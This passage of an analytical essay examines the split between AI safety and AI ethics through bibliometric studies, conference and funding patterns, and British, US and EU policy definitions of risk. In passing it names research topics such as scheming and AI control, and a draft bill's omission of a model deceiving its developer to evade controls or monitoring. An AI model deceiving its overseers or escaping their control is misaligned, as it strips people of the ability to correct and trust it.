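Several critics reject the choice between a focus on present harms and a focus on extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither covers what AI may do in poorer countries. It cites Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before large language models. Johnson traces disputes within responsible AI to an older division between functionalists, who judge a system by its performance, and constructivists, who ask how people and institutions give its outputs meaning.

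Bender and Muldowney consider it untenable to acknowledge the harms of AI while leaving room for "responsible" use, because they think the problem lies in the systems, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence. They disagree with much of AI ethics, which tries to make the systems fairer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have moved furthest from where they began. They were known for *AI Snake Oil*, which covered the present and near-term effects of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, and argued that utopians and doomsayers both mistakenly treat AI as a separate species. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said they would write more about AI's medium-term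 future and less about its present effects.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They chart how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take these human and organisational bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies score high only on the first, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and his colleagues want to take both seriously. They treat alignment as one defence among many and consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

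Kapoor and his colleagues published this while launching a research organisation, so they too have a stake in which questions count as legitimate. But they reject a specific claim about the pace of change, and they want more evidence on whether AI can improve itself, which is a central concern of AI safety. A safety researcher could answer that resilience does not help against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. The bottlenecks might also ease sooner than they expect if AI takes over the work of the institutions that now slow it down.

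## What publication records show about the separation

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely attack each other's field openly in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers into their four modes of engagement and found only 32 attempts to discredit the other side. Most researchers publish their own work, which leaves a record of whom they wrote with, where the work appeared and what evidence they used. Three large studies have used such records to measure how far apart the fields are. All three found a separation, but their numbers depend heavily on how each defined safety and ethics.

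### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers. Those with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609). They labelled authors the same way, by pooling the scores of each author's papers.

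They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had co-written one. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher because a link between the two groups lowers both groups' rates but counts only once in the total.

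These percentages mean little without a baseline, since people who picked co-authors at random would also often pick someone from their own group. If two groups make up shares *p* and *q* of a network, random mixing gives a homophily of *p*² + *q*². But Roytburg and Miller's table of authors has three groups: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed. The right baseline depends on what they did with the mixed authors, which they don't explain. Their percentages allow a check:

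1. If 73.5 percent of safety authors' links stay within safety, there are 2.77 safety–safety links for every link between the fields.
2. If 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within ethics, there are 2.14 ethics–ethics links for every link between the fields.
3. Together, 4.92 of every 5.92 links join members of the same group, which is 83.1 percent.

This matches the published total exactly, so the calculation has only two groups. Those groups must include the mixed authors, because someone whose papers contain only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords. Without mixed authors, there would be no links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to one side. If so, they are wrong to describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field.

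Pure safety authors make up 55 percent of the pure authors and pure ethics authors 45 percent, so random mixing would give a baseline of 50.5 percent. The link counts above give almost the same baseline, 50.6 percent, without any assumption about how the mixed authors were divided. Treating the mixed authors as a third group would give a baseline of 38 percent, which is not comparable with a two-group count. The observed homophily is therefore about 33 percentage points above chance.

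Some of that excess comes from the method. Coauthors' labels both depend partly on their joint paper, so they tend to match even if neither person cares about the other's field. If two people share one paper and have one separate paper each, and a coin toss decides each paper's field and breaks ties, their labels will match 62.5 percent of the time rather than 50. Pairs who write together repeatedly would match more often still. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels among authors and by rewiring the links, but both procedures remove this effect from the baseline. Shuffling the papers' labels and recalculating the authors' labels would be a fairer test. The separation is probably real, but smaller than the gap between 83 and 51 percent suggests.

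Only 9.5 percent of the papers are mixed, but 51 percent of the people with two or more papers are. About half of the regular authors have used vocabulary from both fields, which doesn't fit well with the idea of sealed communities. This is weak evidence of cooperation, though, because the keyword lists overlap in meaning. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single paper on explaining a model's decisions could make its author mixed.

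### Are the links between the fields fragile?

The study's best-known claim is that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics. This claim is in the abstract of the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, but the figure in their results is about authors. They found that 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5 percent of authors.

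When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people would stand between almost any two groups. The network's shape also explains nearly all of the fragility they warn about. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the share from 88.1 to 50.8 percent with the real labels, and from 86.4 to 47.5 percent with the shuffled ones.

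A better measure is the share of pairs connected by a short chain. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent in networks with random labels, a real but modest gap. Pairs of safety researchers were the best connected, at 23.6 percent. Pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 percent, were slightly less connected than safety–ethics pairs. AI ethics spans several disciplines, and its specialities may be about as far from each other as they are from AI safety.

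Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship data can't establish that, because they don't show why researchers didn't work together.

### The growth of safety research

Silva and Oduro gave language models the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, excluding workshops and other side events. The models identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. A different model classified samples of the papers again, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements.

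The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout. The sharpest rise in safety papers came after ChatGPT's release, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 69 more papers.

Part of this growth comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They counted research on highly capable systems as safety and put the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. Under their rules, research on attacks that fool image classifiers counts as reliability, while research on attacks that fool large language models counts as safety. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some work that would once have counted as reliability came to count as safety, though its purpose had changed little. This makes the rise in share look steeper,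 but it can't easily account for a thirteenfold increase.

The date when safety overtook ethics is even more sensitive to definitions, because a lead of 69 papers in one year could disappear if the boundary moved slightly. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that both studies classified. The labels matched for 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27 percent met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Silva and Oduro classified most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers over the whole period, whereas Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many on ethics as on safety.

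Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies' frontier safety frameworks use something like it, and they wanted to know which harms it leaves out. That is a reasonable aim, but the choice means their results reflect the definition as well as researchers' behaviour.

### Harm and race in the abstracts

Only 11 percent of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts. The counting rule explains some of this gap. Neither generic "harmful content" nor catastrophic risk counted on its own, so an abstract that raised only human extinction would not have counted as mentioning harm to people. Silva and Oduro had also defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so the high ethics figure is unsurprising.

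How often safety papers mention social harm also varies by subject. About a third of the papers are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and just 2 percent of those mention social harm. The figure is 22 percent for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 46 percent for the few papers on auditing. A paper about a language model's internal structure may involve no particular victim, but the count shows that safety researchers usually present their work as research on models, even when its purpose is to protect people.

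Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. These counts partly reflect the study's scope rules, under which research on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that race research being classified as ethics is "partly true by construction".

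To avoid this problem, they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the labels. One of them, the number of safety papers that mention race, does depend on the labels, because a paper on racial bias will usually have been classified outside safety before anyone counts. The other two measures are better. Of 254 papers that focus on race, wherever they were classified, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. And 139 of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 percent of all the papers.

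The vocabulary result holds even for some research on safety techniques. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to improve a model's behavior, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Their abstracts call this an ethics problem. This suggests that the division between the fields depends on the kind of harm as well as the technology. But the researchers chose those words themselves, and the abstracts don't show whether anyone had discouraged them from calling it safety.

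Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". Their counts are consistent with this explanation, but also with the line following research methods or researchers' academic backgrounds. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing similar harms to different groups, which they did not do.

### What silence means

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On both measures, 95.4 percent of the papers scored below 3, which counted as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 place the fields side by side, 59 try to bridge them, and 32 confront the other field.

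Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and another 21 and 34 percent mention it without going further. These figures don't show that researchers refused to engage. A refusal requires an occasion, such as a reviewer's request to discuss related work, and published papers rarely record one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also don't compare these fields with other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and robotics, so it is impossible to tell whether 95 percent is unusually high.

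Their more detailed results suggest ordinary specialisation. About 20 percent of the disengaged papers propose ways to make models robust against attacks or unusual inputs, but none of the 59 bridging papers does. The bridging papers are about three times as likely as the disengaged ones to deal with moral reasoning, and more than twice as likely to deal with how a model learns what people want. Researchers engage with the other field mainly when they must ask whose values a system should follow.

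Of the 32 hostile papers, 26 came from ethics. Differences between the two samples could have affected this count. The ethics papers all come from that field's two main conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). By Silva and Oduro's count, about two thirds of ethics papers appear at general machine learning and language conferences, where authors may be less inclined to write polemics. The safety papers come from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Hostile remarks by safety researchers may also be more common on forums and social media, which the study leaves out.

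The scores are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and agreement was at first only fair to moderate. It improved after they looked at the language model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not fully independent.

They also compared the wording of titles and abstracts and found that the two fields have grown more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more alike. If the trend is real, the fields may be converging in subject even though their members seldom work together.

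### Conferences and forums as filters

A field's work can drop out of the publication record without anyone attacking it, because each conference expects certain subjects and kinds of evidence. AI ethics has its own conferences, where legal analyses and interview studies are normal submissions. AI safety has no large peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so its researchers can either submit to the big machine learning conferences or skip peer review. Those conferences and the language conferences together published 97 percent of the safety papers.

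In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that safety work often appears first as a preprint, a paper posted online before any journal or conference has accepted it. They therefore added preprints to their sample, but they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for parts of the community. Roytburg and Miller, and Silva and Oduro, did not add preprints to their samples.

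This may help to explain the oddest result in Silva and Oduro's study. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers cover scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or AI control (keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm). AI companies emphasize these dangers in their safety frameworks, and safety researchers cite them when they ask for public support. Anyone who judged the field by these conferences would conclude that it hardly studies catastrophic risks.

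Conference reviewers may have rejected such work, but there are other possible reasons. Some of the topics were only two or three years old when the sample ended, and results about weapons can be dangerous to publish. Researchers who want to influence a few AI companies can reach the right readers faster through a forum post, but outsiders may not count the post as research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would reduce this problem by requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their own methods.

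Shares of publications can mislead. Agent foundations, a more theoretical kind of safety research that analyses mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, but the number of papers went from about six to eight. The share fell because research on language models grew, not because conferences stopped accepting work on agent foundations.

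### Metrics as filters

The two fields also rely on different evidence. The table gives the share of papers in Silva and Oduro's sample that use each method or kind of evidence, and a paper can appear in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics, such as benchmark scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
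| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a particular system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Both fields rely mostly on automated metrics, and most ethics papers at these conferences are technical, so the fields differ less than the labels "technical" safety and "social" ethics imply. But safety research almost entirely lacks evidence from people and from systems in use, which takes longer to collect and may need ethical approval.

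A preference for metrics can determine which problems get studied. If reviewers expect a new method to beat older ones on a benchmark, researchers will favour problems that have a benchmark or that they can build one for. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave well make up 72 percent of the safety papers, and researchers can do all three with a computer and an existing model. It is much harder to score a paper on how a company should respond if its model escapes.

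The same selection seems to apply to ethics research. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, for which computer scientists have precise mathematical definitions. FAccT and AIES publish work on governance, accountability and the participation of affected people, which rarely appears at the machine learning conferences. An ethics researcher with a theorem about privacy can choose either kind of conference, but one who relies on interviews is probably limited to FAccT and AIES.

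Reviewers may create filters of this kind simply by applying the standards they know, without thinking that interviews or catastrophes are illegitimate subjects. That differs from Smalley's attack on Drexler, but the effect on a researcher's career can be similar if universities and companies hire based on papers at the big conferences.

### Exclusion or specialisation

Organic chemists and astronomers rarely write papers together because they trained in different departments, use different instruments and attend different meetings. AI safety and AI ethics could have separated in the same way, without anyone keeping them apart, and all three bibliometric studies would then have found much the same patterns. Published papers can't show whether boundary drawing caused the separation, because they leave out the work that somebody stopped. The table lists evidence that could show this.

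| Evidence | If one field is excluded | If the fields are just specialised | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions and decisions | Its papers face a higher bar than others with the same reviewer scores | Few of its papers arrive, and they face the same bar | Public for one large conference |
| Reviewers' comments | Reviewers say the subject does not belong | Reviewers find the same kinds of fault as elsewhere | Public for the same conference |
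| Failed grant applications | Panels turn down the subject whatever the quality of the proposal | Panels turn down weak proposals from both fields | Funders generally keep them confidential |
| Authors' reasons for choosing a venue | They expect rejection because of their subject | They want to reach specialists | A few interviews |

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) makes rejected papers and their reviews public. Reviewers score each submission, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, recommends whether to accept it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analysed 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026. They found that a paper's topic helped to predict the decision even after they accounted for its scores. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5,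 acceptance rates for two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues did not compare safety with ethics. Their closest evidence comes from 2024, when authors could label their papers as work on society and fairness. That area was among the three most disadvantaged, which hints that ethics papers had a harder time. But the label was available only that year, and the researchers warn that its meaning may have been unclear. They also stress that equal scores need not mean equal quality, since reviewers in one speciality may be more generous than those in another.

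Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR submissions whose scores were close to the threshold for acceptance. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with the same scores. Prejudice could explain the gap, or area chairs could have noticed real differences in quality that the scores didn't reflect.

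To test whether some groups face a higher bar, Ibrahim and colleagues followed papers after they were accepted or rejected. If a group faces a higher bar, its accepted papers should later do better than other people's, because only its stronger papers get in. Its rejected papers should also do better, because some of them deserved to be accepted. The researchers looked at citations, originality and, for rejected papers, where the work eventually appeared. Across 27 tests covering institutions, countries and gender, they found no reliable sign of a higher bar, though they don't treat this as proof of fairness. The gap was concentrated among papers already online as preprints, so area chairs may have been using the authors' identities as a clue to quality.

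Researchers could apply the same method to safety and ethics by labelling ICLR submissions as safety, ethics or neither, comparing decisions on papers with equal scores, and tracing what happened to the rejected papers. This would be harder than comparing institutions because citation habits differ between fields, and a safety paper might collect more citations because more people now work on safety. Safety researchers also tend to post preprints, which would make their identities easier to discover. Reading the reviews would help with both problems, because a reviewer who writes that fairness "is not a machine learning contribution", or that loss of control is science fiction, is drawing a boundary whatever happens to the paper later.

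Some evidence suggests that the choice of reviewers matters. Xu and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics matched reviewers to the type of contribution a paper made, and that less conventional kinds of paper were then no longer at a disadvantage. The organisers did not run a controlled experiment, but if the matching caused the improvement, some of the earlier rejections reflected a poor fit between papers and reviewers.

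ICLR is only one conference, and NeurIPS publishes full records only for the papers it accepts. Even complete records would miss people who never submitted. The safety researchers who told David Krueger why they avoid machine learning conferences mostly described staying away as a choice. But people also learn which conferences are likely to reject their work, and after a few years even they may find it hard to say whether they chose to leave or were excluded.

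## How funders and governments move the line

Conference reviewers mostly judge work that someone has already paid for. Funders choose among projects that are still proposals, and governments can write a risk into an institute's remit or into law. Both can favour some risks over others without having to show that the ones they favour are real or that the rest are not.

### Who pays for AI safety

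Open Philanthropy was the main private funder of AI safety for most of the field's history. Its spending on technical research rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017 and nearly $82 million in 2021, though a single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total.

In 2023 it also contributed about $5 million to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Gieryn had used the NSF's grants as an example of where the line around science runs in practice, and this money helped to bring AI safety inside that line. The programme's title is broad enough to cover both driverless cars and superintelligence, so professors could apply without taking a view on extinction.

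Governments have since begun to spend on a similar scale. According to a public tally of itemised grants posted in July 2026, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the tally's method can't support so definite a claim. It counts whole programme budgets as grants, including C$50 million that Canada will spend over five years. It also seems to leave out running costs. It lists $159 million in total for Britain's AI institute and its grants, while figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) imply that the institute's budget is about $80 million a year.

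The philanthropic figures are also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy had not published its annual total for 2025. Including what it has since announced, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for about $350 million since the start of 2023, some of it for causes other than AI. The government programmes in the tally come to about $335 million over roughly the same period, so either side could be ahead. The money also pays for different things, since a university researcher can apply for a grant but not for the part of an institute's budget that pays its own staff.

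The tally's other main finding is that grants and research attention rarely coincide. The most striking example is interpretability, which received only about $1 million in itemised grants but attracted 37 times as many papers as expected for that sum. But Anthropic and other companies fund much of this research, and the tally excludes the salaries they pay. It also lists a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, separately. The mismatch probably reflects which spending is public more than whether money and research go together.

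### Who pays for AI ethics

Nobody seems to have made a comparable tally for AI ethics. It would be harder to make because much of the research takes place in law schools, sociology departments and civil rights organisations, whose funders may not label it as AI ethics. The largest single figure available is the $200 million that ten American philanthropies announced in 2023 for work on present harms, but this covers campaigning and public services as well as research.

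In 2019 the NSF and Amazon began a joint programme on fairness in AI that was about as large as the later programme on safety. Each planned to give about $10 million over three years. In *Social worlds analysis of AI ethics*, Kennedy quotes Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, who complained that the partnership let Amazon help "define the parameters of 'fairness'" and rewarded researchers who met "positivist criteria". Kennedy argues more generally that because companies supply the money, data and computing power, academics end up studying technical fixes for bias that leave the companies' business models unchanged.

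Neither Kennedy nor Whittaker compares the winning proposals with the losing ones, so it isn't clear how much Amazon's money affected which ones were chosen. The objection still has some force, and it applies equally to Open Philanthropy. In both programmes, before reviewers had read any proposals, a private partner helped decide which topic a public agency would fund.

### Britain sets bias aside

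Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune* that it also focused partly on social risks, including misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

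In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, bias had been at most a sideline, and the government was changing the institute's stated definition of safety to match the one it already followed in practice. The change still matters to outside researchers, because they could previously cite the institute's stated purpose when proposing a study of bias, and that purpose now rules such a study out.

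Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that it would match what the public expected of such a body, and that other parts of the department were already dealing with bias. He didn't say that research on bias was poor or that the harm was small. His decision was about which office should do the work. That is reasonable for a minister to decide, but its effect depends on the other offices' budgets.

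One of the two alternatives he named was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The government opened it in October 2023, offering up to £400,000 in total. The renamed institute's first grant fund offered up to half that amount, £200,000, for each project, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund covered protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of highly capable systems.

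In his letter, Kyle also kept loss of control within the institute's remit, citing the international safety report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Britain's definition of "security" therefore covered the main subject of AI safety but not that of AI ethics.

Critics of the change had different objections. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the security institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argued that using frontier models in defence work creates security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. The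 security institute could in principle study those risks, but it would be examining its own partners' plans.

### "Demonstrable risks" in Washington

The United States made a narrower choice four months later. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement mentions neither discrimination nor loss of control, although "such as" left room for other subjects.

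The seemingly neutral word "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone already knows how to test. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a chemical synthesis and have a chemist mark the answer. In June 2025 nobody could run an equally direct test of whether a future model would escape its operators. Cohere used its rule against "speculative risks" in much the same way, but to prioritise the risk of discrimination, whereas the Commerce Department prioritised the risk from weapons.

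Supporters of the institute were less troubled. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That was true of the tests for weapons and hacking, but less true for researchers whose subjects were not on the new list.

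The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the centre, had already changed its agreement with outside research partners. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from partners, and instead asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The AI safety and AI fairness communities had argued for years over which of them deserved official attention, and the new agreement dropped both terms. The *Wired* report doesn't show how many partners changed their research.

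The government thus kept using the word "bias", but with a different meaning. Most AI ethics researchers use it to mean that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", where the concern is a model's politics. Congress had similarly kept a feasibility study in the 2003 nanotechnology Act but changed the study's subject.

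Researchers also lost grants they had already won. In April 2025 the NSF said it was terminating awards that did not match its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. These projects had passed peer review, and the agency did not claim the science was bad. The terminations went well beyond AI, and the NSF gave no separate figure for AI, so the total for AI ethics remains unknown.

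The names changed again in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still say "AI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hendrix recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026) that in November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether AI might be responsible, and the secretary replied, "We call it 'SI' around here".

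In 2009, leading AI researchers associated the word "superintelligence" with science fiction. It is now the official US name for all AI, including spam filters. The change has not helped people who study superintelligence in the old sense, and may have made their subject harder to name in a grant application.

### Which harms the law names

A law has to define a risk before it can require anyone to reduce it, and legal definitions vary as much as researchers' do. Wang compares two American documents that use the word "safe". The 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the harms a safe system should avoid. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A hiring tool that rejected every Black applicant could have met SB 1047's standard but not the Blueprint's.

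The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a short compulsory list with a long optional one. Companies choose whether to sign, and the part on safety applies only to the most capable models. Those that sign must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

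Companies must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives discrimination, privacy, mental health and the concentration of power as examples. But each company decides whether any of these is serious enough in its own model to need a full assessment. A company may therefore keep its commitment even if it looks only briefly at discrimination, but it breaks that commitment if it skips the weapons assessment.

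Near-term harms can also get the strictest treatment, an outright ban. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A ban requires no estimate of likelihood or threshold for severity. The harm was familiar, the victims were identifiable and few people would defend the product, so legislators did not need to settle what AI safety means.

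The amendment that introduced the ban also delayed protections against discrimination. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's law therefore doesn't consistently rank present harms above or below future ones.

Members of the US Congress have concentrated on the most advanced models. As of early December 2026, three main proposals were under discussion, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the European rules.

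| Measure | Harms it singles out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Companies that sign must assess all four |
| EU nudification ban | Fake sexual images of real people; child sexual abuse material | Nobody may offer the product |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Evaluation and reporting, but no binding federal safety standards |
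| MONITOR Act | Dangers from advanced models; its sponsor cites loss of control | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Models' unintended actions against third parties; rapid growth in capabilities | Evaluators inside companies, liability, and possible limits on growth |

The wording matters most in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*, 2026). The Act grew out of a longer draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft's definitions with those in state laws. California's current law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The federal draft left out the words "single incident".

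Omitting those two words could decide whether a company has to consider accumulative risks, which Kasirzadeh distinguishes from single overwhelming events. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred suicides, one at a time, would never meet the Californian test. Under the federal wording, those deaths might together count as a catastrophe, unless another part of the definition excluded them.

The draft was also narrower than state law in its definition of a critical safety incident, which did not include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If federal law does not require companies to report such deception, researchers who study it will have fewer real cases to work from and will depend more on laboratory experiments, which sceptics already call artificial.

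Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the federal draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws. In a report carried by ArcaMax, he said that the states had done "far more" on child safety and consumer protection. His objection was serious while the draft would have overridden many state laws. The bill as introduced was milder. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have displaced new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. By December, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

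Legislators are no longer embarrassed to talk about catastrophe. In 2003 the sponsor of the nanotechnology bill complained that people thought his subject was science fiction. Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, now uses the same comparison to argue for legislation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called developers losing control of AI agents "science fiction come to life".

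All these measures leave a good deal for companies to decide. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. If a law only requires a company to have such a framework, the company's own list of harms helps determine what the law covers in practice.

### From a named risk to a group of specialists

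Once a government names a risk, officials need a test for whether a model poses it. Building the test costs money, and running it creates jobs. The people in those jobs become the experts officials consult the next time they draw up a list of risks.

A single executive order took most of these steps for cybersecurity, and no order of this kind exists for discrimination or loneliness. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, issued in June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to arrange for the secure release of frontier models. It gave the budget office 30 days to find existing grant programmes that could pay for AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities, and directed the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists.

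Officials sometimes move the line because of new evidence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that administration officials spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. They changed their position after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented ability to hack. The evidence was about hacking, and the order's money and jobs went to that subject. Officials learned little from it about the chance of losing control of a future system, and nothing about bias.

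Chemistry took longer. The Commerce Department named chemical weapons as a priority in June 2025, but Scale AI didn't publish DualChem, a set of test problems meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, until October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the government's centre. Researchers can now compare models on DualChem and write papers about the scores, the kind of evidence that machine learning conferences prefer. Scale sells data and testing to AI developers, so Kennedy's concern about industry's part in setting standards applies here too.

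Testing for a risk also makes it look easier to demonstrate. Each new model gets a score for chemistry, and a high score is a reason to fund more chemistry tests. A danger without a test produces no scores, and officials may take the lack of scores as a sign of safety. Later evidence will therefore tend to support the first list of risks, regardless of what was on it. Officials still had good reasons to start with weapons, since the possible harm is severe and the tests are feasible.

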